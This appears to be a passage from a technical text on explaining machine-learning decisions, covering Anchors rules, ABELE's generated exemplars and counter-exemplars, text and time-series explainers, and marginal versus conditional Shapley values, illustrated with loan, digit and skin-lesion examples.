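| Income at most 900 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |

If both conditions are needed for a refusal, only the two-condition rule is an anchor. If either is enough, Anchors returns "25 or under" because it covers the most applicants. This rule gives a correct reason for the refusal, which is better than the scores of zero that occlusion gave both fields. But Anchors returns no counterfactual rule, so the clerk does not learn that his income alone would also have led to a refusal.

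### The search

With 20 possible conditions there are about a million possible rules, so the program searches selectively:

1. Start from the empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one more condition that x satisfies. Drop any extension that covers no more inputs than the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions can't raise coverage.
3. Sample inputs that satisfy each candidate, query the black box about them, and keep the B candidates with the highest precision. The 2018 experiments used B = 10.
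4. Keep sampling any of these whose precision might lie on either side of τ, until it is clear whether the rule passes.
5. Return to step 2 until no candidates are left, then return the anchor with the highest coverage.

Keeping ten rules protects against a bad early choice, which a search that kept only one could never undo.

Step 3 is a bandit problem, like that of a gambler trying several slot machines to find the best one. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each try is a query that either does or doesn't return the original decision. The algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's precision. When searching for a single best rule, it takes one more sample for the leading rule, which has the highest average, and one for the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance,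 set to 0.1 in the experiments, so the chosen rule may be up to 0.1 less precise than the best candidate.

### How many samples a rule needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is sufficient for any rule. If p is the true precision and p̂ is the share of n samples that get the original decision, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, which means 738 samples.

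Suppose the data have 12 features, each supplying one condition. Drawing 738 samples for each one-condition rule would take 8,856 queries. If the program kept ten of those rules, they would have 65 different two-condition extensions, and testing those would take another 47,970 queries. The 95% confidence would still apply to each rule separately. To have 95% confidence in all 77 estimates at once, the program would need 1,607 samples per rule.

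The adaptive search often needs far fewer samples. It can drop a rule with a precision of 0.3 after a few dozen samples if the leading rules have precisions close to 1. It can also accept a very precise rule quickly. If a rule's true precision were 0.95 or less, 59 matching decisions in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The search needs somewhat more than 59 because it checks its bounds repeatedly.

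But a rule close to the threshold can need many more than 738 samples. Distinguishing a precision of 0.96 from 0.95 takes 18,445 samples under Hoeffding's inequality. KL-LUCB's bounds are tighter near 0 and 1, but the test would still take thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a wider tolerance or a cap on the number of samples for such cases, but either one weakens the result.

Their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Language models are slower to query. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation for Llama 3 8B classifying film reviews. Their method stores an unfinished rule, with a precision of about 0.8, for inputs it has already explained. When a similar input arrives, it replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest match in the new input, such as replacing "best" with "nice", and continues the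 search from there.

This reduced the average time for Llama to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. For five smaller models, which take less compute to query, the speedup was between 1.7 and 2.1 times. The finished rule still has to pass the precision test on the new input, so a poor match leads to extra conditions instead of a less precise rule. For Llama, rules grew from an average of 4.3 conditions to 5.4, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The explanation a person gets can also depend on whose cases the program explained earlier.

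### Whether people predict the model better

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's decisions on new cases. They first simulated users on three datasets, covering income, rearrest after prison and loan defaults, with three types of model for each. Simulated users who applied an anchor wherever its conditions held were right 93% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 66% to 81% for those who applied LIME's formula to every case.

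This comparison favours anchors, because LIME's formula was never meant to apply everywhere. The team therefore also simulated a user who relied on LIME only above a confidence threshold. They tuned the threshold on the test data until LIME's precision matched that of anchors, which a real user could not do. LIME then covered more cases in five of the nine comparisons, and anchors covered more in the other four.

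The team then recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and rearrest tasks, each student looked at ten predictions and then guessed the model's decisions on ten new cases. They guessed ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. Each student saw LIME explanations for one dataset and anchors for the other. For two photographs, students predicted a question-answering system's replies to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. They could always answer "I don't know". The table gives the share of guesses that were right and, in brackets, the share of cases on which students guessed.

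| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% (79.6%) | 68.3% (89.2%) | 100% (43.1%) |
| Rearrest | 83.1% (63.5%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 97.8% (24.6%) |
| First photograph | 61.5% (39.8%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 93.0% (31.9%) |
| Second photograph | 68.4% (30.8%) | 76.3% (54.2%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

Anchors mainly helped students recognise when they didn't know. On the income task, students with LIME guessed right on 61% of all cases and wrong on 28%, while those with an anchor guessed right on 43% and made no mistakes. Which is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. On the rearrest task, students were just as precise with one LIME explanation as with one anchor, and guessed on more than twice as many cases. A second LIME explanation lowered their precision to 72.9%, compared with 95.8% for two anchors. On the income task, two explanations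 of either kind gave similar precision. Students were also faster with anchors, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. The group was small, and the students already knew what a model and a prediction were.

Anchors are less useful for close decisions. For a man whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor had nine of a possible 12 conditions. An anchor this long shows that the prediction is fragile, but it applies to hardly anyone else. Two anchors that lead to different predictions can also apply to the same case. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely and suggest a higher precision threshold if it happens.

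### Which words end up in the rule

By default, the standard program for text gives each word outside the candidate rule a 1/2 chance of being replaced by the placeholder "UNK", rather than substituting similar words as the 2018 paper describes. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) worked out which words this procedure selects for classifiers simple enough to have an obvious explanation. They analysed an idealised version that tries every set of words, uses each set's exact precision and returns the shortest set that meets the precision threshold, choosing the most precise if there is a tie. The classifiers multiply each word's count by a weight that is higher for words found in fewer documents.

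Under these assumptions, the anchor never includes a word that the classifier ignores. If the classifier responds to either "good" or the pair "not" and "bad", and a review contains all three words, the anchor is "good", the shorter of the two reasons. The actual program estimates precision from samples and can include words that the classifier ignores.

An anchor can also omit a word that the classifier requires. Suppose a review counts as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs m times, at least one copy survives the sampling with probability 1 − 1/2^m. With four copies, this probability is 93.75%, below the 95% threshold, so the anchor must include both words. With five copies, it is 96.9%, so "good" alone is enough and "very" drops out of the explanation, although the classifier still requires it. Runs of the standard program showed the same switch, with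 some variation.

Lopardo and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers and long texts, the search approximately adds words in order of their coefficient times their rarity weight, highest first, until the rule passes. They compared this prediction with the words that the standard program chose, dividing the number of shared words by the number that appeared on at least one list. The average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.32 for film reviews. For predictions with a probability below 0.75, it rose to 0.82 and 0.59. When a classifier is very confident, many short rules pass and the program picks one more or less at random, so a reader can't assume that the words in such an anchor matter more than the ones it leaves out.

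### Cutting numbers into bins

Anchors needs every numerical feature cut into bins, and its rules can use only the bin edges as thresholds. Suppose a bank decides based only on income and refuses everyone who earns 900 or less, but the clerk's bin runs from 700 to 1,100. If incomes are spread evenly across the bin, a rule that uses that bin is right only half the time. Even a rule that fixes the bin of every field has a precision of 50%, so the search can't fall back on a rule that matches x exactly, as it could without bins. The Alan Turing Institute lists arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations, along with the chance of finding no suitable rule.

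Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, compared five ways of choosing the bins. Quartiles, deciles and a clustering method ignore the model's decisions. The other two methods use those decisions to place the bin edges, and one of them, MDLP, is also designed to use as few bins as possible. Delaunay scored the rules from 0 to 1 by combining their precision with their coverage, after dividing coverage by the share of inputs that get the same decision. On records of Titanic passengers, MDLP scored 0.93, quartiles 0.42 and deciles 0.33. MDLP had the best average rank across five datasets, but quartiles did better on the adult data, where they scored 0.98 and MDLP scored between 0.65 and 0.96, depending on the model.

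### Checking anchors by formal reasoning

A program with access to the model's internals can check a rule without sampling. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) does this for boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small trees. It translates the model into logical constraints, and a solver then looks for any possible input that satisfies the rule but gets a different decision. If the solver finds none, the rule holds without exception.

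In a small example, the model classified a pit viper as a reptile. The anchor was the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad also satisfies this rule, but the model classified it as an amphibian. To repair such a rule, the program starts with all the facts about the instance and removes those the rule doesn't need, trying to remove the anchor's own conditions last. The repaired rule requires a backbone and a tail, and no feathers, milk, fins or legs.

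The team checked an explanation for every distinct record in five datasets. They also tested LIME's highest-ranked features as if they formed a rule.

| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME rules with a counterexample | Average conditions in an anchor | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
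| compas | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

A single counterexample puts a rule in the second column, even though an anchor with 95% precision is allowed some exceptions. The table therefore shows that most anchors are not strict guarantees, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimated what share of all the possible inputs covered by an anchor get the original decision. They used small neural networks that can be written as logical formulas, and a program that approximately counts the inputs satisfying a formula. For 300 inputs from each of three datasets, Anchors gave an average precision of about 0.99. The precision found by counting differed from this by an average of 0.13 on the lending data, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.34 on adult.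 When they counted only inputs that differed from the one being explained in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps fell to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20, so distant inputs explain only part of the difference.

### What the precision figure refers to

One defence of Anchors is that its precision is meant to hold only under its own sampling distribution. The formal counts weight every combination of values equally, even rare or impossible ones, while Anchors fills in the free fields from real records. Suppose a model refuses everyone who satisfies a rule except people with a guarantor, and 1 in 100 applicants has a guarantor. The rule's precision is 99% when sampled from the applicants, but 50% when each combination is counted once, because half of the combinations include a guarantor. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful to a bank whose mix of applicants stays the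 same. If the bank starts advertising to people with guarantors and they become a fifth of its applicants, the rule's precision drops to 80%.

The reply does not cover every counterexample, since the toad was a record in the dataset. It also makes the guarantee only as relevant as the sampler. Delaunay tried two samplers for text on ten examples per dataset. On film reviews, anchors scored between 0.98 and 1 when the missing words were replaced with a placeholder, and between 0.35 and 0.52 when they were replaced with other words. On tweets, anchors scored higher with other words than with the placeholder.

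A refused applicant who receives an anchor therefore knows that, unless the sampling was unlucky, the model would also refuse at least 95% of the invented applicants who satisfy the rule. The applicant does not learn which of them would be exceptions, or how the model treats people who don't satisfy the rule. Anyone who can query the model can estimate the rule's precision for a group they care about, such as last year's applicants. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 randomly chosen members of that group who satisfy the rule are enough to estimate the precision to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

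## Generating exemplars and counter-exemplars

Changing pixels one by one rarely produces a believable picture. Each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and changing fifty of them at random usually leaves the same digit with specks on it. Turning a 9 into a 4 requires erasing the stroke that closes the top of the loop and leaving the rest alone, which random changes to separate pixels will almost never do. Searching for the smallest change that flips the decision often finds scattered changes too faint to see. Text has a similar problem, since replacing words one at a time soon produces sentences like "The soup was Tuesday".

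ABELE, which extends LORE to images, changes a short code that represents the whole picture. A small change to the code alters many pixels together, in ways that resemble the differences between real pictures.

### From a picture to a code and back

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture x into a code z of k numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation, x̃, from the code. Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE with codes of four numbers for mnist, eight for fashion (small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and sixteen for cifar10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles).

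An ordinary autoencoder can leave gaps between the codes of its training pictures, and a code from a gap may decode to a meaningless image. An adversarial autoencoder adds a third network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from a chosen distribution, usually a bell curve. Meanwhile, the encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator can't distinguish from those draws. After training, the codes of real pictures should fill the same region as the random draws, so most draws should decode to plausible pictures.

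To explain a decision, ABELE follows these steps:

1. Encode the picture x as z.
2. Generate codes near z with LORE's genetic search.
3. Discard codes that the discriminator scores below 0.5.
4. Decode the rest into pictures and record the black box's decision about each one.
5. Fit a decision tree to the codes, using these decisions as labels.
6. Read the factual and counterfactual rules from the tree, as LORE does.
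7. Draw new random codes, keep those that satisfy one of the rules and pass the discriminator, and decode them. The factual rule gives exemplars and the counterfactual rules give counter-exemplars.

The discriminator checks only codes, so a code that passes can still decode into a poor picture. The tree can also misclassify a new code. A user should therefore submit each picture from the last step to the black box before treating it as an exemplar or counter-exemplar.

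ABELE shows pictures instead of its rules because the rules mean nothing to a reader. Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, give the rule for a lesion that a network classified as a melanocytic nevus, a common mole. The rule has six conditions on a code of 256 numbers, starting with "number 7 is above −1.01". Under the counterfactual rule, the lesion is a basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, if number 7 is −1.01 or less, but nobody knows what number 7 stands for. ABELE can also move in small steps from z to the code of a counter-exemplar and decode each step, so the viewer sees the picture gradually change from one class to the other.

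In one example, a network correctly classified an image of a 9. Some of the exemplars looked very like a 4, but the top of the loop was still closed. One counter-exemplar had a gap at the top of the loop, and the network classified it as a 4. Another was too thin in the lower part, and the network classified it as a 7. Similarly, the network classified a boot with a poorly defined neck as a sneaker. A user can guess from these images what the network responds to, and test the guess by drawing more digits.

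### What ABELE's saliency map measures

ABELE also returns a saliency map. The score of pixel i is

s_i = median of (x_i − e_i) over all exemplars e,

where x_i and e_i are the brightness of that pixel in the original and in an exemplar. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in x and of 190, 150 and 40 in three exemplars, the differences are 10, 50 and 160, so its score is 50.

Guidotti and colleagues interpret areas with scores near zero as those that must stay the same for the picture to keep its class, and other areas as those that can change. On this reading, for example, a 9 could have a more compact loop and a boot could have a higher neck. The exemplars give some support to the claim that the other areas can change, since they differ from x there and keep its class. But they differ in many pixels at once, so they don't show that each pixel could change alone.

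The first part doesn't follow from the formula. The corner of a digit picture is black in x and in nearly every exemplar, so it scores zero whether or not the model uses it. Measuring the corner's effect would require changing it and querying the model, as occlusion does. A pixel can also score zero when it varies widely without changing the class. If its differences in five exemplars are −120, −60, 0, 60 and 120, the median is zero. The map therefore shows how x differs from typical nearby members of its class, rather than how much each pixel affects the model.

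The decoder's errors end up in the map too. Each difference has two parts:

x_i − e_i = (x_i − x̃_i) + (x̃_i − e_i).

The first part, the error in rebuilding x, is the same for every exemplar, so taking the median does not reduce it. If the decoder fails to reproduce the buckle on a shoe, the map will mark the buckle as changeable, even if the model relies on it. Comparing the exemplars with x̃ instead of x would remove this error.

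### Tests on digits, clothes and photographs

Guidotti and colleagues explained a random forest and a neural network on each of the three datasets. They first measured how often ABELE's tree and LIME's linear formula agreed with the black box on the neighbours each method had generated. ABELE did better on the random forests for all three datasets, while LIME did slightly better on the neural networks. ABELE's fidelity varied much less from picture to picture than LIME's. As in the LORE tests, they scored the two methods on different neighbours, so these figures are only a rough comparison.

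The team had no human participants, so they tested the examples with a program that gave each new picture the class of its most similar example. With one to four examples, ABELE's exemplars and counter-exemplars gave better accuracy than prototypes chosen from the dataset by two standard methods. With more examples, one of those methods, MMD, did better, and ABELE's additional examples seemed to cause classification errors. The test measures how well the examples represent the true classes, which is the purpose of prototypes, but not whether they help anyone understand a particular decision.

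Another test measured how much the saliency map changes when the picture changes slightly. The score, called a local Lipschitz estimate, is the largest value of

(distance between the two maps) / (distance between the two pictures)

over pictures close to x. The table gives average scores for the neural networks when the nearby pictures were real ones that the network put in the same class. Lower scores mean steadier maps.

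| Dataset | ABELE | LIME | Occlusion | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist | 0.380 | 1.475 | 0.734 | 0.391 |
| fashion | 0.451 | 1.618 | 0.904 | 0.413 |
| cifar10 | 0.575 | 1.919 | 1.08 | 0.471 |

ABELE was much steadier than LIME, and the results were almost the same when Guidotti and colleagues added random noise to x instead. But a simple map of the network's gradients was steadier than ABELE on two of the three datasets. Steadiness also doesn't show that a map is correct, because a program that returned the same map for every picture would get a perfect score of zero. The team attributes ABELE's steadiness to the autoencoder, a type of network also used to remove noise from pictures. If the encoder filters out the noise, the map can stay the same even when the noise affects the black box.

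Finally, they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with black, grey or white and checked whether the black box's decision stayed the same. ABELE did best on cifar10 with all three colours. On fashion and mnist, it was among the best with grey and white, but with black it was average on fashion and poor on mnist. The test is poorly suited to ABELE's map because it keeps the pixels with the highest scores, which Guidotti and colleagues interpret as pixels that can change without affecting the class.

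### When the decoder is poor

An exemplar can only show details that the decoder can reproduce. On cifar10, the typical pixel error in reconstructed photographs was 20.26 for the autoencoder's training photographs and 45.12 for new ones. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, the second figure is about 18% of the range. The errors for mnist and fashion rose by only about a tenth on new pictures, from 39.80 to 43.64 and from 27.41 to 30.15. The cifar10 autoencoder had apparently learned details specific to its training photographs. It also encoded each photograph in only sixteen numbers, which left little room for details such as the texture of fur. If a classifier recognises cats by their fur, exemplars without visible fur can't reveal this.

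The size of the reconstruction error doesn't show whether it changes the black box's decision. The error on new mnist pictures was almost as large as on cifar10, but a digit can lose a lot of detail and remain readable. *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* (Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) uses a more direct measure, reconstruction accuracy, which is the share of inputs x that the black box classifies the same way after reconstruction (b(x̃) = b(x)). If it is 70%, then for three inputs in ten the search for neighbours starts from a version that the black box classifies differently.

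A better generator would reduce these errors. Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many small steps, can produce far sharper photographs than a small autoencoder. But the sharp details can come from the generator's training data instead of the picture being explained. Viewers can see that a blurred patch is unreliable, but they cannot see that a realistic patch of fur was invented.

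### Skin lesions

Medical images are a harder test. Metta and colleagues trained a ResNet classifier on 80% of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight categories. Its accuracy, averaged over the categories, was 0.838 on the held-out photographs but 0.488 on the official test set of the competition that supplied the data, possibly because that set included types of lesion the network had never seen. For a lesion of an unknown type, ABELE could still generate convincing pictures of a known type.

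Their first adversarial autoencoder suffered from mode collapse: it kept generating the same few pictures. A tree can't learn much from such neighbours. The team fixed this mainly by training in stages, starting with pictures of 7 × 7 pixels and doubling the width five times to reach 224 × 224. They also added noise to the training pictures and had the discriminator examine batches of codes together, which makes repetition easier to detect. The final version's error ranged from 0.08 for the most common type of lesion to 0.24 for the rarest, so the generated pictures are least accurate for the conditions with which a doctor may have the least experience.

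Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, describe an online survey with 156 participants, 27% of whom had studied medicine or dermatology. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* is an earlier report of the same survey, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. The survey had ten questions, each with four tasks:

1. Look at an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and choose between two possible diagnoses.
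2. Look at a lesion with the network's diagnosis, and rate your confidence in the diagnosis from 0 to 100.
3. Look at the same lesion with ABELE's explanation, and rate your confidence again.
4. Rate how much the exemplars and counter-exemplars helped, and how much you trust them.

In the first task, participants chose correctly 82% of the time on average. Those with medical training scored 91% and the others 79%. Guessing would give 50%, but nobody did the task without an explanation, so the survey can't show how much the explanations helped. The participants with medical training may have recognised many of the lesions without an explanation.

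Average confidence in the network rose from 67.69 before the explanation to 77.12 after it. But the largest rise, 21.95%, came on the sixth question, the only one where the network's diagnosis was wrong. Participants saw exemplars and counter-exemplars that supported the wrong diagnosis for that question. Metta and colleagues suggest that people resist one piece of bad advice but adjust when further advice agrees with it. Increasing people's confidence in a wrong diagnosis is a serious problem for a medical tool, although this evidence comes from one question. The exemplars also couldn't independently confirm the diagnosis, because ABELE selects exemplars to which the network gives the same diagnosis.

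Participants with medical training were more cautious after the sixth question, whose diagnosis was wrong, although nobody had told them so. Their confidence averaged 78.04 on the first five questions, 56.19 on the sixth and 63.95 on the last four. Among all participants, confidence recovered almost completely, from 60.03 on the sixth question to 66.71 on the last four. People over 55 started with low confidence, and it fell further after they saw the explanations. Both experts and non-experts found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars.

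The team also computed deletion and insertion scores for 200 pictures. ABELE's average deletion score was 0.461, compared with 0.711 for LORE and 0.736 for LIME, where lower is better. Its average insertion score was 0.748, compared with 0.471 for LORE and 0.417 for LIME, where higher is better. These results suggest that ABELE's maps contain some information about which pixels affect the network, even though the formula doesn't measure that effect. However, ABELE ranked single pixels while the other two methods ranked whole segments, so part of its advantage may come from the disruption that scattered changes cause in a network.

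### Short texts

XSPELLS applies the same idea to short texts such as tweets and reviews. It uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes each text as a distribution over nearby codes instead of a single code, so that codes between those of two training texts are more likely to decode into sentences. XSPELLS draws 600 random codes, keeps the 200 closest to the original text's code, and fits a tree to the black box's decisions about the decoded sentences. The explanation consists of five exemplars, five counter-exemplars and the most frequent words in each group.

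Generating useful sentences has proved difficult. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) compares several methods on a review in which the word "bland" seemed to decide the classification. XSPELLS returned generic words and sentences. A version of ABELE for text returned mostly identical counter-exemplars, because its genetic search had converged on a few sentences. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) also concludes that simple sampling in a latent space gives neighbours that are either too similar to each other or too far from the original. Both papers propose competing methods and illustrate the problem with two texts, so they don't establish how often it occurs. A fidelity score could hide the problem, since a tree can easily match the black box on copies of two sentences.

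Generated text can also expose a real fault in a classifier. *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (2020) describes sentences generated to score highly on a review classifier that was 85% accurate, as examples of a whole class rather than of one decision. Some of them showed that the classifier confidently treated reviews with words such as "good" or "great" as positive even when the text said "not that good". Anyone can confirm this by submitting such a review to the classifier.

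### Time series

LASTS explains decisions about time series, such as heart recordings or readings from a machine's sensors. Spinnato and colleagues encode the series, search for the closest code that gets a different decision, and generate neighbours around that code. They build the saliency map by comparing two decoded series, the rebuilt original and its closest counter-exemplar. This avoids including the error in rebuilding x in the map, as ABELE's formula does.

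LASTS also produces readable rules, because before fitting the tree it describes each decoded series by the short shapes it contains, or by how closely some part of it matches a shape. For example, a rule might depend on whether a heart recording contains a certain sharp dip, which a doctor can look for, rather than on the seventh number in a code.

Adding noise to a code can move it into a region where the decoder has had little training. Suppose each number in the codes follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the program adds noise with standard deviation θ. The variance grows to 1 + θ², so the new codes are more spread out than those the decoder learned from. LASTS corrects this by shrinking the result:

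new code = (z + θu) / √(1 + θ²),

where u is random noise with variance 1. The variance is then 1 again. The correction has a cost, because the neighbours no longer centre on the starting code. With θ = 0.5, they centre on 0.89z, which is slightly closer to the average series.

Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent method, CELT, in *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification*. They train the latent space for generating counter-exemplars, so that codes of the desired class form clusters and other codes lie further away. CELT then edits as few short segments of the series as possible, which makes the counter-exemplar easier to compare with the original.

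### Real neighbours instead of generated ones

A program can also look for examples among real records. The nearest like neighbour is the closest record that gets the same decision as x, and the nearest unlike neighbour is the closest one that gets a different decision. Both are real records, so they are always realistic and no decoder can distort them.

The closest real record may still be very different from the case being explained. Our clerk is 22 and earns 800. Suppose the nearest approved applicant is 31 and earns 1,400. The clerk can't tell whether age or income made the difference. A generated applicant who is also 22 but earns 905 would show that income alone can change the decision, provided the bank's model approves that application. Retrieval also requires access to a set of records, and showing one to the clerk could reveal another person's private information.

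*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the nearest training record with a different label as the counter-example and treats its distance as a measure of how hard the change would be. However, the label is the outcome recorded in the data, which may differ from the model's prediction. If a bank once approved an applicant whom its current model would refuse, that record isn't a counter-exemplar for the model. Querying the model once for each retrieved record is enough to check this.

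They found that these neighbours were closer in regions where the classes overlap. They therefore recommend giving a counter-example in those regions and a list of important features where the classes are well separated. Where the model has had too little training data, they recommend giving no explanation.

A close unlike neighbour can mean that the input is unusual, rather than an ordinary case that nearly got a different decision. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, found that inputs that differ from the training data tend to lie closer to the decision boundary than ordinary ones. They measured distances in the network's second-to-last layer, so their method needs access to the model's internals. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, their score ranked an unusual picture as more unusual than an ordinary one 97% of the time, compared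 with 83% for the best of the eight existing methods they tested.

Some methods for time series combine retrieval and generation. Native guides starts with real series that could serve as counter-exemplars and adapts them. CoMTE works on series with several channels, such as the sensors on one machine. It changes the decision by replacing as few channels as possible with channels from a real series. This keeps the counter-exemplar closer to the original, but its combination of channels may never occur in practice.

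### Separating the classifier from the generator

The class a black box assigns to a generated picture is a fact about the black box, however the picture was made, but features the pictures share may be due to the generator. Suppose all the exemplars for a mole show skin without hairs. The classifier may need hairless skin to recognise a mole, or the decoder may be unable to draw hairs. More exemplars from the same decoder can't show which explanation is right, but a user can paint hairs onto one of them and query the classifier again.

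A user can also replace one component at a time to find out where a pattern in the exemplars comes from. They can keep the autoencoder and explain a second classifier that gives each picture a random class. If the exemplars still show hairless skin, the autoencoder is the likely cause. They can also keep the original classifier and try a different generator. A pattern that appears with both generators is less likely to be an artifact of either one.

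Metta and colleagues reduced the 256 numbers in each skin-lesion code to two. From these, a random forest could separate melanoma from benign keratosis with 85.60% accuracy, and melanoma from ordinary moles with 78.53% accuracy. Plots of the codes may help doctors distinguish these conditions, as the team suggests, but they don't explain the ResNet's decisions, although they could easily be mistaken for an explanation. The team trained the autoencoder separately from the ResNet, so the plots would look the same whatever diagnoses the ResNet gave.

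The most direct way to test a counter-exemplar is to make the same change to the original input. If the network classifies a generated digit with a gap in its loop as a 4, a user can erase the same pixels from the original 9 and run the network again. If the output changes to 4, the gap was enough to change the decision. If the output is still 9, the generated digit must also have differed in some other way that mattered, such as the thickness or slant of its strokes.

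## Neighbours that do not resemble real data

LIME's module for tables and LORE's mutation step both draw a new value for each feature independently of the others. In real data, features depend on one another. For example, well-paid people tend to put more money into their accounts, and a person's age limits how many years they can have worked. A program that draws age and years of work separately will eventually generate a 22-year-old with thirty years' experience.

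Such inputs can be very common. Suppose a bank records income and monthly deposits, each rescaled to follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.95. Among real applicants, the difference between the two numbers has a standard deviation of

√(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95) = √0.1 ≈ 0.32.

If a program draws the two numbers independently, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. About 0.3% of real applicants have a difference larger than three times the standard deviation among real applicants, compared with 50% of invented ones. With ten unrelated pairs of this kind, only about one invented applicant in 1,000 would have no difference that large in any pair.

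The black box also returns decisions about these applicants, but its training did little to determine them. Suppose one model approves everyone with an above-average income, and another approves everyone with above-average deposits. They agree on 1/2 + arcsin(0.95)/π, or 90%, of real applicants, but on only about half of the independently drawn ones. Training could produce either model with similar accuracy, so the decision about someone with a high income and low deposits may be an accident. A model can also act differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, so an explanation built on artificial inputs cannot by itself show that the model treats real applicants acceptably.

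But the same figures are a reason to use unrealistic inputs. The two models follow different rules, and for nine in ten real applicants, a model's decision would not show which rule it follows.

### True to the model or true to the data

Much of the debate about unrealistic neighbours concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a model's output among its features. To compute them, a program starts with no features known and adds the instance's values one at a time. It records how much the model's average output changes at each step, then averages each feature's changes over all orders. The result depends on how the program fills in the features it has not yet added.

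Marginal sampling, also called interventional, copies the missing features from a random real record, whatever the known features are. Anchors does the same for tables. Conditional sampling, also called observational, draws the missing features only from the values that occur alongside the known ones. If v(S) is the average output when the program knows the features in the set S, the two versions are

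marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose a model outputs the applicant's income and ignores deposits. The table explains the output for an applicant whose income and deposits are both 1, using the correlation of 0.95.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Income known | 1 | 1 |
| Deposits known | 0 | 0.95 |
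| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of income | 1 | 0.525 |
| Shapley value of deposits | 0 | 0.475 |

With conditional sampling, deposits receive nearly half the credit because they predict income well, but an applicant who increased their deposits in response would gain nothing.

Marginal sampling can mislead too. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns more than 900, except that, through an accident of training, it refuses pensioners under 30, a group from which the bank has never had an applicant. The model approves a 70-year-old pensioner who earns 1,500. If 20% of applicants are under 30, replacing her age with a random applicant's leads to a refusal 20% of the time, so her age appears to have helped her. But age has made no difference for any pensioner who has actually applied. Conditional sampling would never generate a pensioner under 30, so it would not produce these refusals.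 Her age could still get some credit for what it reveals about her income, as deposits did in the table, but none for avoiding a refusal that no real applicant has received. A tester looking for faults might still prefer the marginal result, because a 29-year-old with a disability pension could apply next year.

People who want explanations to be true to the model argue that a feature should score zero if changing it never changes the output. Those who want explanations to be true to the data object to judging a model by inputs that can't occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the question being asked. The researchers trained a linear model on health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional sampling gave a nonzero score to body mass index, which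 the model did not use. They point out that this can help detect bias, because a model may use other features as stand-ins for a sensitive one that its designers left out.

For a refused loan, Chen and colleagues prefer marginal sampling. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the Shapley values came from marginal sampling. This is largely because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is also how much the output changes when the feature is set to the average. The test also doesn't account for whether an applicant could change one feature without changing others.

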